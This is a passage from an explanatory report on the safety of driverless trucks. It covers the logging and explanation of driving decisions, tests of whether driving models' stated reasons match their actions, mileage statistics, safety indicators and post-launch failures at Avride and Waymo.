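| Assessor checking a claim | Whether the truck does the right thing for the right reason | Test results over many decisions, including the failures | Weeks |
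| Crash investigator | What the truck detected, decided and did, and when | Protected records that outsiders can read | Months, if someone secures the data at once |

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) also sorts explanations by how soon they are given, from milliseconds in an emergency to years after the trip. The fastest explanations are for a passenger or backup driver who might have to take over, so nobody needs them that quickly when the cab is empty.

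The police officer needs less detail than anyone else who relies on the truck's explanations, but faces the greatest risk if they are wrong. When Aurora's trucks are immobilised, amber lights in the sensor pods above the side mirrors flash out of step to show that it is safe to approach. The officer can then phone the company and open a lockbox of documents. Giving the wrong reason for the stop would cause confusion, but a false "safe to approach" signal could kill someone, so the signal should depend on the state of the brakes and drive system rather than on the planner's output.

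### What the truck has to record

Explaining a decision later requires data that the truck saved at the time. Aurora says its trucks log sensor data, the state of the ADS and the vehicle's performance, and protect a predefined set of this data in a crash so that engineers can reconstruct the event. Its safety report does not specify how many seconds the set covers.

A truck's sensors produce too much data to keep all of it. At one gigabyte a second, for example, twenty hours of driving would fill 72 terabytes. The truck therefore keeps recent sensor data in a buffer and saves it permanently only after a trigger such as hard braking, a fault or an impact. It can keep smaller records, such as the list of detected objects and the chosen path, for the whole trip.

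A trigger fails if the truck does not detect the event. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied vehicle hits a girl crossing the road alone and nobody sees it. In a survey of 296 people, 97% expected the vehicle's software to detect that it had hit someone. A loaded truck barely slows when it hits a person, so it could carry on and overwrite the only evidence. An hour's buffer would take 3.6 terabytes in this example, and would allow time for a passer-by to phone the police and for the police to phone the company.

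American recording rules require less than an investigator would want. The federal regulation on event data recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, specifies data such as speed, throttle and braking just before a crash, but it covers only light vehicles whose makers choose to fit a recorder. Texas requires automated vehicles to have a recording device, but one that stores only speed and direction appears to meet the state's definition. California's vehicle code requires the ADS's sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. In the TuSimple crash, a 30-second recording would have shown the truck swerving but not the origin of a command two and a half minutes old. None of these rules requires a record of why the software chose a manoeuvre.

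To rerun the decision from a recording, engineers need the sensor data with its original timestamps, the exact software build, the order in which messages arrived, any random numbers the software used, and the state of its memory at the start. Tracking software, for instance, stores each object's past positions, so a replay that starts one second before the braking may give it too little history.

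Engineers should replay the recording unchanged before they edit it. If the truck braked on the road but does not brake in the replay, the replay is missing something, and what they learn by editing the recording may not apply to the original decision.

### Planners that engineers can read

Replaying a mistake does not show which part of the software caused it. *AI Transparency* (Bagnell, 2024), written for Aurora, gives the example of a truck that fails to move off at a green light. The software may have missed the light, read it as red, or wrongly predicted that another car was about to run its own red light. The planner may also have made a poor choice from correct information. Aurora's software produces a readable output at each of these steps, so engineers can find the first wrong one. If a single model turned images directly into steering and braking, they could only add training data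 and retrain it, without knowing whether that would fix the problem.

Bagnell also argues that readable outputs greatly reduce the data needed for testing, because engineers can check whether the software reads traffic lights correctly without trying every arrangement of surrounding traffic. This is true of faults within one component, but engineers still need to test the whole truck to find faults in how components interact, such as a planner tuned for steadier detections than it now gets.

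Engineers can trace a decision only so far. Bagnell compares the software to a person who can say "I thought the light was red" but not why. He also calls it an "implementation detail" whether Aurora's internal predictions are explicit, such as "red", or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that carry the same information but that nobody can read directly. The difference matters a lot for explaining a decision. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a robotaxi model that produces both readable objects and embeddings. Other software checks the objects while the car drives, but if the planner also uses the embeddings, the objects may not include the information it acted on.

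Aurora calls its combination of learning and fixed rules "Verifiable AI". Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, explains why fixed rules such as stopping at red lights are not enough. No simple rule can determine whether a small gap in the next lane is big enough to merge into, so the software has to learn that judgment from expert drivers.

*AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes a planner that proposes a range of paths many times a second, leaving out any that a truck could not physically drive. It ranks them with a learned reward, a score that is higher the more a path resembles what an expert would do, and follows the best one. Engineers build the more complex rules into the ranking, including some for situations human drivers have rarely met, such as wrong-way traffic on an interstate.

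The probability that an expert would choose path i, according to the model Bagnell describes, depends on its reward r:

p(i) = exp(r(i)) / Σ exp(r(j))

In an invented example, a truck comes up behind a slow van. Keeping its speed has a reward of 3.0, braking 2.0 and moving left 1.6. A rule about following distance rules out keeping its speed. That leaves braking with a probability of 60% and moving left with 40%, so the truck brakes.

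The log now shows that a named rule prevented the truck from keeping its speed. This part of the explanation is faithful as long as the code that rejects the path also writes the log entry. The log shows that the choice between braking and moving left was fairly close, but not why braking scored 2.0, because a learned model produced that score. The software can also apply a rule correctly to wrong information. As Bagnell notes, "don't depart the roadway" only works if the software can correctly locate the roadway.

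Torc likewise puts hand-written rules around its learned planner and describes the rules as inherently interpretable. Urmson calls Aurora's approach the only safe and viable one. Neither company's account includes measurements of how often its explanations are right, so an assessor should treat readability as an aid to testing and still ask for the tests.

### Attribution maps, edited scenes and written reasons

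To explain the parts of a decision that come from a learned model, engineers can use an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which colours the areas of an image that most affected the output. They can make one by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, or by covering small patches of the image in turn and rerunning the model. The map does not show how the model classified the objects in those areas. Some maps merely trace the edges of objects. Engineers should check for this by scrambling the model's weights and making the map again, because a map that hardly changes was not explaining the model.

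Counterfactual simulation, in which engineers change one thing in the scene and rerun the decision, comes closest to showing what an investigator would call a cause. In an example from Atakishiyev and colleagues, a car's decision changes from "stop" to "go" once a pedestrian is erased from the image.

Vision-language driving models can write reasons for their decisions, such as "slow down for the red traffic light". These reasons are easy to read but may have little to do with the path the model plans. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, points out that some produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the text. This design avoids the delay of long written reasoning.

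The times below are rough estimates based on the 80 milliseconds for perception in the earlier invented latency budget and on the hypothetical ten-billion-parameter model running on a vehicle computer.

| Method | Where it can run | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Logging readable outputs and rule results | On board | Very little, since the software has already calculated them |
| Attribution map from pixel changes | On board in principle, usually in a data centre | About 80 to 160 ms per image |
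| Attribution map from 400 covered patches | Data centre | About 32 s per image |
| Edited scene and rerun | Data centre | Minutes or more, mostly for making and checking the edit |
| Written reason of 20 words | On board | About 1.5 s |

A truck at 65 mph travels 44 metres while the model writes the reason for its decision. When the explanation is for a remote specialist, the truck can use less computation by filling in a template, such as "stopped for [object] at [distance]", from the planner's own log.

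### Removing the stated cause

An explanation for a driving decision can sound right and still be wrong, so engineers need to test it. They remove the stated cause from the recording, rerun the software and see whether the decision changes. If the explanation is that the truck braked for a stopped van, the truck should not brake once the van is removed.

The test needs a control because erasing a van leaves a patch of artificial road, which may itself change the model's decision. Engineers therefore make a second copy of the recording and remove a similarly sized object, at a similar distance, that was not part of the explanation. If the decision changes there too, the first result is only weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

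The control should be an object with no plausible influence on the vehicle's behaviour, such as a car parked well off the road. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a distractor and distinguishes it from active and dormant objects. An active object, such as a green light, affects the vehicle's behaviour now. A dormant one, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, does not affect it yet but could within half a second. A dormant object would be a poor control, because a careful driver might well respond a little to the waiting pedestrian.

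On a truck, the edit also has to cover every sensor. If engineers erase the van from the camera images but leave it in the radar and lidar data, the truck may rightly keep braking. Deleting the van from the list of detected objects is much easier but tests only the planner. Engineers also have to decide beforehand what counts as a change in the truck's response, for example braking less than half as hard.

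In this invented example, a developer tests 200 brakings. Removing the stated cause changes 150 of them, or 75%, which looks like a good result. Removing the control object changes 30. Comparing the two edits for each braking gives a clearer picture:

| What changed the decision | Number | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the stated cause only | 128 | The explanation is probably faithful |
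| Removing either object | 22 | The decision is fragile, or both objects mattered |
| Removing the control object only | 8 | The explanation names the wrong object |
| Neither | 42 | The truck had another reason to brake |

Only 128 of the 200, or 64%, clearly support the explanations, and given sampling error, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 71%. The 42 brakings that neither edit changed need a closer look, because a truck can have two good reasons to brake, such as a stopped van and a red light. Suppose engineers also remove the second obvious cause, and 25 of the 42 decisions change. Those explanations were incomplete but not false. The other 17 are the most useful results of the test, because the truck braked for something that nobody has identified.

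The developer should also split the results by type of cause. If the stated cause was a person in 20 of the braking events and only 7 of those explanations passed, there is a serious problem that the overall pass rate of 64% does not show.

### What tests of driving models have found

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models that write a reason before they produce a path. The methods also apply to trucks, but the numbers do not, because these are research models for cars.

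In one test, they left the images alone and edited the reason, for example turning "nudge left" into "nudge right". They also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. To give the result a scale, they compared it with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. In another test, they simply checked whether a model that wrote "left" or "right" produced a path that ended on that side. The percentages for edited and deleted reasons below come from their average distances:

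| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Effect of changing the reason's meaning | Effect of deleting the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 | 1–8% | 19% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 2–15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 14–19% | 0.2% |

AutoVLA's stated reasons nearly always matched its path, but changing the meaning of those reasons hardly changed the path. The model probably derived both from the images, so they agreed without one causing the other. It needed some text in place of the reason, but what the text said mattered much less. An assessor who checked only for agreement would have rated the model's explanations highly.

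Alpamayo 1.5 did the reverse. Giving it a wrong reason changed its path, so the words have some influence, but deleting the reason made no more difference than paraphrasing it. This suggests that in normal driving the words add little to what the model gets from the images. The direction it stated also matched its path less often than a coin toss would.

That last result may be too harsh, because Manalu and colleagues used the endpoint of the path, and many of Alpamayo's stated moves were small nudges. On a road that bends to the right, a vehicle that nudges left within its lane still ends up to the right of where it started. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, measured paths against the lane instead. They first discarded unreliable reasons, then judged by hand whether the paths carried out the rest. For Alpamayo 1.5, 74 of 100 did. Their sample also included decisions about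 speed, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but it is still a problem that about a quarter of the paths did not match a sound reason.

Yu and colleagues rejected 50 of 150 reasons for driving decisions, and 43 of those included something that the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Reasons for following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. One annotator labelled most of the cases alone, though a second agreed on 9 of the 10 they both checked.

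Manalu and colleagues also erased the object named in each reason, in 425 cases across three models. They used a tool that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded edits that left traces such as the glow of a tail light. The models' new reasons no longer mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging. However, the new path did not always match the new reason, and the paper gives examples but no count. They compared these edits with blanking the cameras, but not with erasing an object that the reason had not mentioned.

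Other results conflict on whether a model's written reasons influence its driving. Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 several contradictory reasons for a single scene, and its path never changed. Manalu and colleagues tested the same model on 349 scenes and found a modest effect. In *VLADriveBench*, a set of simulated tests that Yu and colleagues summarise, Alpamayo 1.5's reasons also influenced its driving, but those of another model, ORION, did not. On balance, the evidence suggests that Alpamayo 1.5's reasons have some influence, but far too little to treat its written reason as the cause of what it did.

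Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about what caused a vehicle's behaviour in recorded scenes. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered better did not plan more accurate paths. With only 13 models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but developers cannot substitute good answers for driving tests.

### The SimLingo patterns

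A safety case for a truck with such a model would need claims about language as well as driving. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) wrote two reusable pieces of argument and tried them on SimLingo, a model that drives a simulated car from camera images, follows spoken-style instructions and comments on its driving. Their method, RAISE, extends the usual hazard analysis to include what should happen when an instruction is safe.

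Engineers use one pattern to argue that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions, and the other to argue that it accepts safe ones. Each pattern splits its claim by situation, such as crossing an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking or reversing, into claims narrow enough for test results to support. Engineers have to label each combination of instruction and situation, because the same instruction can be safe in one situation and deadly in another.

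Driverless trucks take suggestions from remote specialists rather than orders from passengers, and the patterns suit those suggestions well. The truck should reject "proceed" when somebody is under the trailer and accept it when the road is clear. A developer would have to add situations, because none of the nine that RAISE lists covers a vehicle standing still after a collision. The developer would also need evidence from real trucks, since the SimLingo argument holds only inside a simulator.

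The patterns do not argue that SimLingo's comments are true, and the researchers leave explainability to future work. That gap matters, because SimLingo answered only 34% of Chembu and colleagues' questions correctly, where guessing would have scored about 46%. (They counted answers in the wrong format as errors, which lowers the score.)

A developer could fill the gap with a third pattern. Its claim might be that when the truck's log records a cause for braking, that cause was responsible at least 95% of the time. The developer would split this claim by type of cause and support each part with exact replays, removals and controls. Showing a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence takes 59 tests without a failure for each type, so ten types would need 590 tests.

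### What an explanation is evidence of

Researchers and developers disagree about what explanations contribute to safety. Urmson argues that Aurora's approach makes it possible to show regulators that the system is trustworthy. Atakishiyev and colleagues think that explanations can make driving safer as well as build trust. They cite an experiment in which security researchers put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and sped up. They suggest that a passenger could have pressed an emergency button if the car had displayed "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating".

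The explanation in the example would have been faithful, but the car would still have been speeding. A faithful explanation is evidence about why the vehicle acted, and the action itself has to be tested separately. A driverless truck also has nobody to press the button, so any benefit has to come from engineers reading the logs later or from software that checks the explanation immediately.

Explanations have worked better for finding faults. Among the 100 sound reasons that Yu, Feng and Elbaum examined, the path was unsafe in 7 of the 26 cases where it did not match the reason, and in 2 of the 74 where it did. A mismatch therefore justifies a closer look at the decision, but it is weak grounds for stopping a truck, because 19 of the 26 mismatched paths were safe. On the road, nobody could first discard unreliable reasons by hand, and a path that matched a reason citing a nonexistent vehicle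 would pass the check.

Explanations can also support a safety claim indirectly, by showing that a test measured what it was meant to, as in the earlier example of the dark trailer and the cones. This use requires an explanation that is faithful to how the system made its decision, whereas building public trust requires only a convincing one. A convincing but wrong explanation can lead an engineer to fix the wrong component or an assessor to stop asking questions.

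Reviewers can guard against being misled by an explanation by first watching the recording and writing down what they think caused the decision. A developer can also measure how easily its reviewers are misled. If it mixes 40 explanations it knows to be false with 200 real ones, and the reviewers accept 30 of the 40, their approval of the real ones is very weak evidence that those explanations are correct.

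Having another AI model review the explanations does not solve this. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses Google's Gemini to check each link in a model's reasoning, from the image to the justification, then to the action and the planned path. This helps locate the faulty link, but Gemini is allowed to report an inconsistency between justification and action only if the two directly contradict each other, so a justification that leaves out the real cause can pass. Chembu and colleagues had a leading language model map which objects were affecting a vehicle, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of its maps, most often because it had named a false cause.

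## Learning from miles on the road

Replays and edited scenes can show why a truck braked, but not how often it gets into dangerous situations on real roads. Only driving can measure that, so each mile after launch tests the claims in the safety case. The evidence builds slowly because the most serious crashes are rare, and even an unsafe truck can drive a long way without one.

### What a clean record can prove

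If a truck has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, its probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to about 5% when np is 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, the truck would have had less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate. The earlier figures for tests without a failure follow the same rule.

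On 8 October 2026, Aurora announced that its trucks had completed more than 500,000 driverless miles, according to Financial Express. A fatal crash would almost certainly have made the news, so we can assume there were none. The upper bound is then 3 in 500,000, or 600 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

NHTSA counted about 5,800 large trucks in fatal crashes in 2022. Large trucks drove roughly 330 billion miles that year, so the human rate was about 1.8 per 100 million miles. Aurora's clean record therefore rules out only a rate more than 330 times as high. Showing that its trucks match the human rate would take about 167 million miles without a fatal crash. Deaths in truck crashes fell by about 8% in 2023, and if the rate fell as much, the required distance would rise to about 180 million miles.

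Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the rate for all vehicles at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and arrived at 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods besides driving to prove safety before launch.

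A single fatal crash raises the requirement considerably:

| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.8 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 167 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 263 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 350 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 431 million |

A truck exactly as safe as the human average would be expected to have three fatal crashes in 167 million miles, with only a 5% chance of having none. Even a truck twice as safe would have only a 22% chance. A good truck can therefore fail a test that requires no fatal crashes over that distance, and one early fatal crash is weak evidence that a truck is worse than a human driver.

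Aurora's total was nearly 440,000 miles at the end of June. At its summer pace, the company would need more than seven centuries to reach 167 million miles. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 20 hours a day at an average of 50 mph, would need a little over two years, and the 30,000 trucks that Aurora wants by 2030 would need less than a week. But if those 30,000 trucks had fatal crashes at the human rate, they would have one about every two days. The fleet will produce convincing statistics on deaths only once it is large enough to do a lot of harm if the trucks are less safe than expected.

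Less severe crashes provide evidence sooner because they happen more often. American police record roughly half a million large trucks in crashes each year, or about 1.5 per million miles, so two million miles without a crash would be enough evidence that a truck matches that rate. Human drivers would go 500,000 miles without such a crash nearly half the time, so a clean record of that length is unremarkable. A low rate of minor crashes also may not carry over to fatal ones, because a truck that avoids scrapes in slow traffic could still fail to detect an unlit trailer at 65 mph.

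### Which human drivers to compare with

The rate of 1.8 per 100 million miles covers every kind of road. Aurora runs its trucks between terminals outside dense urban areas, so most of their miles are on highways. Interstates have far fewer deaths per mile than other American roads, so comparing highway trucks with a national average makes them look safer than they are. If human-driven trucks on Aurora's routes had a hypothetical rate of 0.9, the clean distance would double to 333 million miles.

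The benchmark should also match the vehicle and the conditions. NHTSA counts any truck over 10,000 pounds as large, so its figures combine tractor-trailers with local delivery trucks. Aurora keeps its trucks off icy roads, so a fair benchmark would leave out miles people drive on ice.

Crash definitions can differ even more than roads do. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) claims a perfect driverless safety record at 100,000 miles, with "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions". The official rate counts every large truck in a fatal crash, whoever caused it, so the two aren't comparable. Someone also has to decide which collisions to attribute to the truck. If a truck brakes hard for an object that isn't there and a car runs into the trailer, a reviewer who looks only at the car's following distance may blame the car.

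Under-reporting distorts the comparison in the other direction. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Companies with automated vehicles have to report far more. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows* describes a crash in which a pickup rolled into a stationary robotaxi and injured nobody. Two human drivers might well have settled such a crash between themselves.

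An analyst can correct for the missing crashes, but the correction can change whether an ADS looks safer than human drivers. Suppose police records show 2.0 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and an ADS has 2.5. The ADS looks worse, but if police records omit 32% of human injury crashes, the true human rate is about 2.9 and the ADS looks better. Its advantage then depends entirely on an estimate of unreported crashes. This is largely not a problem for fatal crashes because police record nearly all of them.

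The truck's software also changes as the miles accumulate. Jacobs writes in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that by the time Aurora reported 250,000 driverless miles, it had made four major software releases since April 2025. The first release was limited to daytime driving between Dallas and Houston. Later ones added night driving, the route to El Paso, and more varied terrain and climates in the South and Southwest.

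The old miles may therefore come from easier driving as well as older software. If only 100,000 of the 500,000 miles were at night, for example, the bound for night driving would be 3 in 100,000 miles, five times the bound for all 500,000 miles. A developer should publish miles by software release, light, weather and road type, so that an assessor can calculate the bound for each claim.

### What the federal reports contain

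NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, whoever was at fault. An assessor can use these reports to check claims such as Aurora's by picking out the tractor-trailers, separating trucks with an operator aboard from those without, and reading how each crash happened.

We cannot yet establish a crash rate for driverless trucks from these reports. At the rate for human drivers, Aurora's 500,000 miles would produce only about one police-reported crash, so a difference of one or two could easily be chance. The reports also don't include miles driven, so analysts have to rely on the company's figure.

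Monthly totals are even harder to interpret. According to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, NHTSA reported 118 crashes involving automated driving systems nationwide in January 2026, 88 in February and 31 in March. Vehicles may have become safer, but companies may also have driven less or filed reports late. The totals also combine different kinds of crashes, such as a robotaxi hit at a stop sign and a truck that leaves its lane.

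Individual reports are more informative. In a January crash in Austin described by Asianet Newsable, the safety monitor aboard a stopped Tesla robotaxi asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took control and drove the car into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Four more Tesla filings, covered by Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, include one that the company formally classed as a remote-operator collision.

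Aurora's specialists do not steer, so they could not make the same mistake directly, but they could still advise a truck to go around a barricade on the wrong side. A truck developer should therefore count instances of harmful or nearly harmful advice per thousand remote sessions, as well as measuring how quickly specialists answer.

### What robotaxi results can tell a truck developer

Robotaxis have driven far enough for a statistical comparison with human drivers. Waymo has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of June 2026. It reports 841 (82%) fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

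From these figures, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes, while Waymo had about 185. A count of 185 varies by chance by about 14% either way, and even at the top of that range the reduction would be around 79%. Chance therefore cannot explain Waymo's advantage, and a better reason for doubt is how the company estimated the 1,026. The 95% figure is less precise because it rests on fewer crashes.

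Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so it cannot improve its results by leaving out crashes that others caused. A separate check using insurance data supports those results. In 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Claims data have gaps too, but they do not depend on whether someone called the police.

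A truck developer can use Waymo's methods but can't assume that the 82% figure applies to trucks. Waymo's cars spend much of their time on city streets, where they can avoid crashes by yielding at junctions, watching for pedestrians and keeping to the speed limit. A truck on an interstate passes through few junctions, and its long stopping distance leaves it less room to recover from a late decision.

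The robotaxi results show that an ADS can have a much lower injury rate than human drivers over a very long distance, even while its developer keeps changing the software. This makes a similar result for trucks more plausible, but it does not show that any particular truck has achieved one.

### Indicators that give earlier warning

A developer cannot wait for injuries or deaths to discover that something has gone wrong. It needs safety performance indicators, which are measurements whose drift is a sign that a claim in the safety case may no longer hold. Aurora collects data on hard braking, faults and the responses to them, reaction times, and distance from other road users. It also considers inspection and maintenance results and measures of its own safety culture.

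Aurora uses hard braking as its example. A single instance of hard braking may be what the truck should have done, so engineers look for a change in how often it happens, then search for the cause.

An indicator is useful only if a particular reading would make someone act. The claims below come from the earlier worked examples, whose numbers are invented:

| Indicator | Claim it tests | Reading that should prompt action |
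|---|---|---|
| Hard brakings per 10,000 miles | The truck detects hazards early and keeps a safe gap | A clear change in either direction |
| Computer failures per 10,000 hours | Each computer fails no more than once in that time | More failures than chance would explain |
| Time from an event to braking | The brakes take hold within two seconds | Any result over two seconds, or slowest results that creep towards it |
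| Remote-assistance requests per truck | Five specialists can look after 200 trucks | A request every four hours instead of every ten, which would keep four of the five busy on average |
| Gap left when passing people on the shoulder | The truck puts them at no greater risk than a human driver would | A narrower gap after a software release |

To set an alarm for hard braking, suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles a week and has averaged two hard brakings per 10,000 miles, or 20 a week. If the brakings are independent, chance alone makes the weekly count vary by four or five. A low threshold will raise many false alarms, and a high one will react slowly. For a count that varies like this, the options work out as follows:

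| Alarm when the weekly count reaches | False alarms if nothing has changed | Chance of an alarm in the first week if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | One every 9 weeks | 99% |
| 31 | One every 74 weeks | 94% |
| 36 | One in more than 20 years | 76% |

A threshold of 31 seems a reasonable choice. If the rate rises by half instead of doubling, the alarm will take about two weeks on average to go off. But if a developer has 50 indicators and each gives a false alarm every 74 weeks, there will be a false alarm about every ten days. Engineers who get used to false alarms may dismiss a real alarm, so the developer has to save the sensitive thresholds for the claims that matter most.

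The developer should compare each week's count of hard braking with the rate that the safety case assumes, and change that rate only after reviewing the claim that relies on it. Comparing each week with a recent average can miss a steady increase. If the rate of hard braking grows by 2% a week, each count will be only about 5% above the average of the previous four weeks, a difference that random variation can easily mask. After a year, the rate will be 2.8 times as high.

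A sudden fall in hard braking also deserves attention. With an average of 20 hard brakings a week, ten or fewer should occur by chance less than once in 90 weeks. Traffic may have been light, or a new perception model may have stopped detecting something that the truck used to brake for. Fewer requests for remote assistance can also mean that the model is missing something.

After an alarm, engineers should split the count by software version, route, weather and cause. If nearly all the extra braking events come from trucks with the newest release, the company can restore the previous release while it investigates. If they come from one bridge, the cause may be a new sign or a reflection, and the company can route trucks around it. Holiday weekend traffic could also trigger the alarm, so the developer should adjust the expected count for known changes before looking at the result.

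### Why counting disengagements is not enough

During supervised testing, a disengagement happens when the software hands control to the operator or the operator takes over. California has long published the disengagement counts that testing companies report, and people often rank companies by miles per disengagement.

A ranking of companies by disengagements depends heavily on what each company tells its operators to do. One company may tell them to take over at the first sign of doubt, while another tells them to wait and see. The cautious company will have more disengagements and probably fewer crashes. A company can also report fewer disengagements by testing on quiet roads in good weather. And a takeover that prevents a collision counts the same as one made because a lane ends near the terminal.

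The most serious problem is that operators do not always step in. *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) describes a federal investigation of 16 crashes involving Avride, a robotaxi developer that works with Uber. Safety monitors were aboard, but only one crash report noted a monitor trying to intervene. A count of takeovers would have given almost no warning of the other 15 crashes.

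Individual takeovers by a safety driver are still useful, because engineers can replay them without the intervention and count how often the truck would have crashed. But a low disengagement count describes driving with someone in the cab who can take over, and that kind of driving ends once the truck operates with an empty cab.

### Failures that appeared after launch

After a failure on the road, the fleet's developer needs to know what to fix. Perception failed if the software misread the scene. Decision-making failed if the software read the scene correctly but still selected a bad action. Coverage failed if the developer had neither tested the situation properly nor kept vehicles out of it. A single incident can involve all three failures.

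#### Avride's lane changes

NHTSA opened its investigation of Avride on 6 May 2026. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes three kinds of failure among the 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin: cars changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, failed to slow for slow or stopped vehicles, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. One person had a minor injury. According to *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*, NHTSA saw possible signs of "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Avride replied that most of its cars had been moving slowly and that other road users had set off many of the events.

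In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. The planner seems to have accepted gaps it should have rejected, although a car that failed to detect a vehicle beside it would behave the same way. Engineers would distinguish the two by checking whether the other vehicle appeared in the list of detected objects before the car moved over.

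Other crashes could have involved perception. Jones describes a car that hit the door of a parked truck, and another that hit a dumpster. Software can detect a parked truck and still misjudge how far its open door extends into the lane. In a third crash, an Avride car merged into a van while avoiding a truck, which could easily have been a failure to weigh two hazards at once.

The Machine Record's summary of the recall does not mention slow or stopped vehicles ahead. Avride may have addressed these cases in the same update, but fixing lane changes would not by itself show that the cars now brake in time. In a safety case, safe lane changes and timely braking would be separate claims, each needing its own tests.

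Avride also said that its incidents per mile had fallen steadily. An assessor could check this only with the mileage for each software version. Even a confirmed fall in the average rate would be weak evidence of safer lane changes if the company had mainly reduced another kind of crash.

#### Waymo's floods and construction zones

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at roughly 40 mph. Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles, tightened its weather restrictions, updated its maps and installed interim software. According to the Dallas Observer, the company believed it could fix the software without interrupting service. Then two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and by 22 May Waymo had suspended service in six cities.

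The car may have failed to recognise the water, since a flooded road can look much like a wet one. Or it may have recognised the water but misjudged the depth, or decided to drive on anyway. Coverage failed in either case. The immediate remedy was to keep cars away from floods, but the Atlanta incidents show that the first restrictions did not do this reliably.

Waymo's low injury rate did not reveal this weakness because very few of the company's miles involve floods, and a car that drives into one may injure nobody. Hundreds of millions of miles on dry streets therefore provide almost no evidence about flooded roads. Trucks between Dallas and Houston will also meet heavy rain. A truck developer needs a separate claim about standing water, with a depth limit, a way of measuring the depth or avoiding the road, and a rule for pausing the whole fleet when a storm arrives.

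Waymo also recalled software in 2026 over construction zones. These zones test every part of an ADS because cones and temporary signs can contradict both the painted lanes and the map. Perception failed if the cones are missing from the list of detected objects, whereas the decision failed if the list includes them and the planner still crosses the line of cones. If no test contained a comparable layout, test coverage was also inadequate, and retraining the perception model on that one site would not fix it.

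When an Aurora truck finds a lane closed, Aurora can update its map and share the change with the other trucks, but the first truck to arrive has to handle the closure with an outdated map. The developer should therefore test construction zones with a deliberately outdated map. These tests should also use the longest trailer the truck will pull, because a trailer cuts inside the cab's path on a tight bend.

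#### Getting in the way of first responders

In July 2026, NHTSA issued a letter about automated vehicles interfering with first responders. A truck that blocks a fire engine may cause serious harm without hitting anything, so the incident might never appear in crash data. It also might not count as a fault, because a truck that stops when it encounters something unfamiliar is often working as designed.

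If the truck does not recognise a fire hose, a flare or a police officer's hand signal, the fault is in perception. If it recognises them but stops across the only open lane, the fault is in its decision-making. If the developer tested whether the truck could stop at an emergency scene but not whether it could then move out of the way, the fault is in test coverage.

This problem is worse with a truck because it is long and hard to move. A fire crew might push a car aside, but not a loaded tractor-trailer with its brakes locked. Texas requires operators of driverless trucks to plan how emergency services can contact the support team, get the vehicle off the road and arrange towing. The plan also needs an indicator, such as the time from a responder's first call until the lane is clear. If the safety case is based on clearing the lane in 15 minutes, but a tow truck takes 50 minutes to reach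 a remote stretch of interstate, the company has to station help nearer or keep its trucks off that stretch.

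## Judging the safety case and deciding to launch

A reviewer could discover before launch that the nearest tow truck is too far away by reading the towing contract. Most mistakes are harder to find, and reviewers have no standard safety case to compare with. Waymo (2025) writes that the industry has not agreed on how a developer should show that its vehicles are ready to deploy.

### How to review a claim

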